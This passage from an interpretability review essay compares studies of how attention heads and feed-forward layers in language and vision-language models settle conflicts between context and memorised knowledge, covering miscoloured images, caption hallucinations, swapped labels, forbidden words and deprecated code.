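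Intervening on attention heads had a much larger effect. The intervention targeted the 20 heads that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured common knowledge. It multiplied the first group's attention to the image by $1-\lambda$ and the second group's attention to the text by $1+\lambda$. The share of prompts on which the usual word scored higher rose from 27% to 74% in LLaVA, and from 18% to 83% in Gemma. (The paper also gives Gemma's starting rate as 24%.) The same change to 100 random heads made little difference.

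At the strongest setting, $\lambda = 3$, the attention to the image is multiplied by −2, so a head that normally copies "sun" lowers that word's score instead. The percentages also compare only two words. In LLaVA, this setting moved the usual word from an average rank of 3 in the whole vocabulary to 31. The intervention therefore often made the model less likely to name what was in the picture without making it say "moon".

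### Asking what is usual

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tested five models on pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour. For the same picture, a model had to say either what colour the object was "here" or what colour it was "usually". The models answered the "usually" question correctly 92% to 96% of the time when the picture showed the normal colour, but only 18% to 56% of the time when it showed the wrong one, because they often reported the colour they saw.

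The researchers kept only the objects for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of 467. They patched each component's output at the answer position from one question to the other, and looked for components that moved the answer strongly in both directions. They then set the outputs of these components to zero:

| Model | Heads removed | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed | "Usually" answers changed by removing feed-forward layers |
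|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 85% | 1.4% | 74% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68% | 2.4% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75% | 7.5% | No layers qualified |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 96% | 0.8% | No layers qualified |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 89% | 1.7% | No layers qualified |

The paper concludes that models answer from the picture by default, and that a small set of heads, mostly in the second half of the network, brings in common knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, this role is spread across 21 heads. Of the answers that changed when all 21 were removed, 85% did not change when any single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, a single head could change 59% of the "usually" answers.

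The paper acknowledges that the heads may be responding to the word "usually" rather than settling a conflict between the picture and memory. Minder and colleagues found something similar in text, where attention in the middle layers carried the setting for which source to use. The paper also reports a second test, which kept the question fixed and changed the picture. This test picked out many of the same heads, but removing the heads it selected changed 2% to 41% of "here" answers, so the contrast between the two questions was less sharp.

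The choice of examples could also exaggerate the contrast. Qwen-VL 3B answered most "usually" questions according to the picture, and the 73 examples that remained were those it answered from common knowledge, perhaps by a narrow margin. Almost any disruption would change those answers more easily than answers with a wide margin.

### Do the two image papers disagree?

Both papers tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B. In one, the model's feed-forward layers reinforce common knowledge, but in the other, none met the criterion for introducing it. Both results can be right if, for example, a late feed-forward layer adds 1.0 in favour of "red" whenever the prompt mentions a strawberry. Counting preferences would show the layer favouring common knowledge every time, but patching the layer's output between the "here" and "usually" questions would change nothing, because the layer adds the same amount in both runs.

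On this account, feed-forward layers make "red" a stronger candidate but don't determine when the model chooses it. Intervening on LLaVA's last three feed-forward layers had a weak effect, which fits this explanation. Qwen-VL 3B is an exception, since removing three of its late feed-forward layers changed almost as many answers as removing the heads.

The results on attention are also compatible. In the 2025 experiments, attention as a whole favoured the picture, but some individual heads consistently favoured common knowledge. The two papers also searched for heads in different ways. Ortu and colleagues selected heads that directly raised one of the two answers. This method would miss many of the heads in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, because most of them affected the answer indirectly.

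### Objects that disappear from captions

An earlier paper on image captions, *MLLM can see?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found a pattern much closer to the original claim of late override. It examined points where LLaVA-1.5 7B named an object that wasn't in the picture, using the logit lens to check whether a word for something that was in the picture had been ahead in an earlier layer. Where this happened, it was mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 32. In one example, the probabilities of the correct words "umbrella" and "blue" fell sharply from about layer 30, and incorrect words overtook them.

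The researchers then removed the picture and kept the text. The incorrect word was still among the model's likely next words in 91% of cases, and they take this as evidence that learned expectations suppress what the model has seen. This figure should be compared with the same figure for correct words, because many objects that really are in a picture, such as a table in a kitchen, would also be likely next words without it.

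Their correction, DeCo, adds an earlier layer's scores to the final ones:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z^{(L)} + \alpha\, p_{\max}\, z^{(a)}$$

Here $a$ is the layer between 20 and 28 that gives the highest probability to any of the likely next words, $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. DoLa does roughly the opposite, favouring words that gained probability after the earlier layer. In LLaVA-1.5, DeCo reduced the share of captions containing a non-existent object from 45.0% to 37.8%, while DoLa raised it to 47.8%. Both methods helped in InstructBLIP, but DeCo helped more.

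DeCo's success suggests that the earlier layers contain useful information that the final scores don't fully reflect. It doesn't show which late components are responsible, or whether they suppress the correct word or promote the incorrect one. Wang and colleagues also selected only captions with errors, so we don't know how often a correct word that leads in the earlier layers is also the model's final choice.

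### Worked examples with false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), the late layers shift the model's answer towards the context and away from memorised knowledge. The researchers gave models up to 40 labelled examples and then a new text to classify. In the false version of the prompt, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review, for instance, was marked "negative". They used the logit lens to measure how accurately each layer classified the new text.

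True and false examples gave similar accuracy in the early layers. The two accuracies then separated sharply, around layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J. After that, accuracy tended to rise with true examples and fall with false ones. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers to prompts with false examples than running the whole model.

Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of late components to zero to find out which ones caused the decline. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets with false examples.

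| Model | Full model | Without late heads | Without late feed-forward layers | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads had almost the same effect as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the feed-forward layers did very little. The pattern was weaker in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-NeoX, no change was larger than the statistical uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points on each number.

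The researchers also identified attention heads that attend to and copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing five of these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with true examples and prompts with false ones by 39% on average, and hardly affected accuracy when the examples were true. A late attention head can therefore replace a correct answer with a false one from the context, which is the reverse of late override.

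But the correct answer may not have been the most probable one in earlier layers. For tasks with two labels, Halawi and colleagues count a layer as correct if it gives the true label a higher probability than that label's median over the dataset. Suppose a layer gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for every positive review and 0.80 for every negative one. It would score 100% on this measure, even though "positive" is the more probable label for every review. The middle layers clearly contain information about the true class, but this measure can't show which label has the higher probability in those layers.

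Models may also identify the true class as a step towards giving the false label. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, where examples such as "1 + 1 = 3" teach the model to add one to every sum. It reports that models do this in two steps, the second using the result of the first, and argues that they handle false labels in a similar way. For example, a model that has learned to swap "positive" and "negative" must first work out which one applies. If so, the late heads are completing the task that the examples set, and "override" is a misleading name for what they do. The paper also found that two other groups of heads, besides the copying heads, help to process false examples.

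### When the examples disagree with each other

Jiao and colleagues used tasks that models could solve only from the examples, so memory played no part in the conflict. In sums with a hidden operator and a second task with invented words, a single wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 58. When the wrong example made Qwen3-4B change a correct answer to an incorrect one, the new answer followed that example's operator 81% of the time.

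They found two sets of heads that contribute to these errors. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early-to-middle layers, attend strongly to particular positions in the list of examples, and their output changes a lot if the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", in the late layers, push the model towards the wrong example's answer.

Removing eight vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B improved its accuracy on the conflicting prompts by a relative 11%. Removing eight susceptible heads improved it by 4%, and removing eight random heads reduced it by 2%. In Qwen3-4B, removing vulnerability heads helped as little as removing susceptible heads. In one case study, removing the vulnerability heads also made the susceptible heads favour the wrong operator less. So a failure that seems to happen late can partly begin much earlier, even when neither answer comes from memory.

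The late heads seem more general than the early ones. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads.

### Forbidding the obvious word

An instruction can forbid a memorised answer without offering another. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer and told the model not to use that word. One prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris". A fifth of the prompts concern facts like this, and the others include idioms and everyday knowledge.

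The model used the forbidden word more often when that word was more likely without the instruction. The word appeared in 5% of responses when that probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

Rana compared successes and failures within this high-probability group. Under the logit lens, the forbidden word had almost no probability until layer 22 of 28 (numbered from 0). Without the instruction, its probability then rose to about 0.93 in both groups. With the instruction, it reached 0.86 in the failures, but in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22.

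In the last layer, the feed-forward part added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. This resembles late override, in which a feed-forward layer promotes the familiar answer and attention counteracts it. But these numbers measure the forbidden word's logit, not its margin over other words, and the layer could be amplifying a preference already present in its input.

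A patching experiment shows that attention matters more than those numbers suggest. Rana replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction, then let the later layers recompute. In the successes, patching after layer 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. Patching after the last layer, which reproduces the output of the run without the instruction, raised it by 0.38. The last two layers can therefore supply most of the suppression by themselves, and they must use attention to do it, because after the patch only attention can bring information about the instruction back to the answer position.

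It is less clear whether the prohibition causes this attention. The model attended to the words "Do not" about equally in successes and failures. Copy-suppression heads could also produce some of the effect, since the forbidden word already appears in the prompt. A useful control would mention "Paris" in the instruction without forbidding it.

Mentioning the forbidden word can also backfire. The instruction made the word more likely in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. A memory too strong for the instruction to override can't be the only cause of those failures.

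### Programming functions that no longer exist

Code is a practical case, because programming libraries change after a model's training ends. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) asked three Llama 3 models to solve Python problems and noted which functions and operators the models used. The researchers then repeated each problem with a notice that one of these had been removed from the language. In another version, the notice offered a renamed function that worked identically.

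The tests also included false statements about world capitals and Olympic winners. This table shows how often each model kept to its original knowledge. For the factual questions, it uses results from the plainest form of the false statement.

| What the prompt contradicted | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capital | 35% | 89% | 99% |
| Olympic winner | 0% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Function, with no replacement | 95% | 84% | 83% |
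| Function, with a replacement | 83% | 76% | 52% |
| Operator | 95% | 92% | 89% |

Bae and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on memory, but this holds only for their factual questions. In the code results, larger models relied on memory less, probably because following the notice requires finding another way to write the program, and larger models are better at that. Offering a replacement function makes this easier. The 8B model benefited most from it, but still used both the old and new functions in 14% of its answers.

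The scoring probably overstates how much the models rely on memory. A program counts as relying on memory if it contains the removed function anywhere, even if the model avoided it elsewhere. An operator such as "+" is especially hard to avoid. The notices were also invented, so code that ignored them would usually still work in real Python, whereas code that ignored a genuine change would break.

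These experiments don't show whether late layers are responsible. Linear probes identified the conflict in code prompts with 100% accuracy from early or middle layers onwards, but they may have been detecting the wording of the notices. Probes trained on the factual questions were mostly no better than chance on code. The highest accuracy was 81%, in layer 20 of the 8B model.

### Why the late push changes direction

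Attention heads have a causal role in most of the experiments that tested them, whatever the input. The evidence for feed-forward layers is much less consistent. They matter a great deal in Qwen-VL 3B, but very little in GPT-J when the examples are false. The direction of the late push depends even more on the input:

| Input | What the late push favours |
|---|---|
| Wrong-coloured picture, question about what is usual | Common knowledge |
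| Ordinary picture, in captions that went wrong | A word that is often likely without the picture |
| Examples with swapped labels | The false label from the context |
| Forbidden word | The instruction in successes, the forbidden word in failures |

One possible explanation is that the answer requiring more steps arrives last. The model has to set aside the colour in the image to say what colour strawberries usually are, and it has to identify the true label before it can give a swapped one. If it suppresses a forbidden word by detecting that the word is likely, the word has to become likely before the suppression can start. This explanation fits the captions less well, because naming an object that isn't there shouldn't take extra steps.

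An experimenter could test this by making the context answer harder to work out. The prompt could say that France has moved its capital to the city where the Colosseum stands, instead of stating that the capital is Rome. If extra steps explain the timing, "Rome" should appear later than with the original prompt, and the late layers should push more strongly towards the context answer. If late layers mainly add memorised facts, they should still push towards "Paris".
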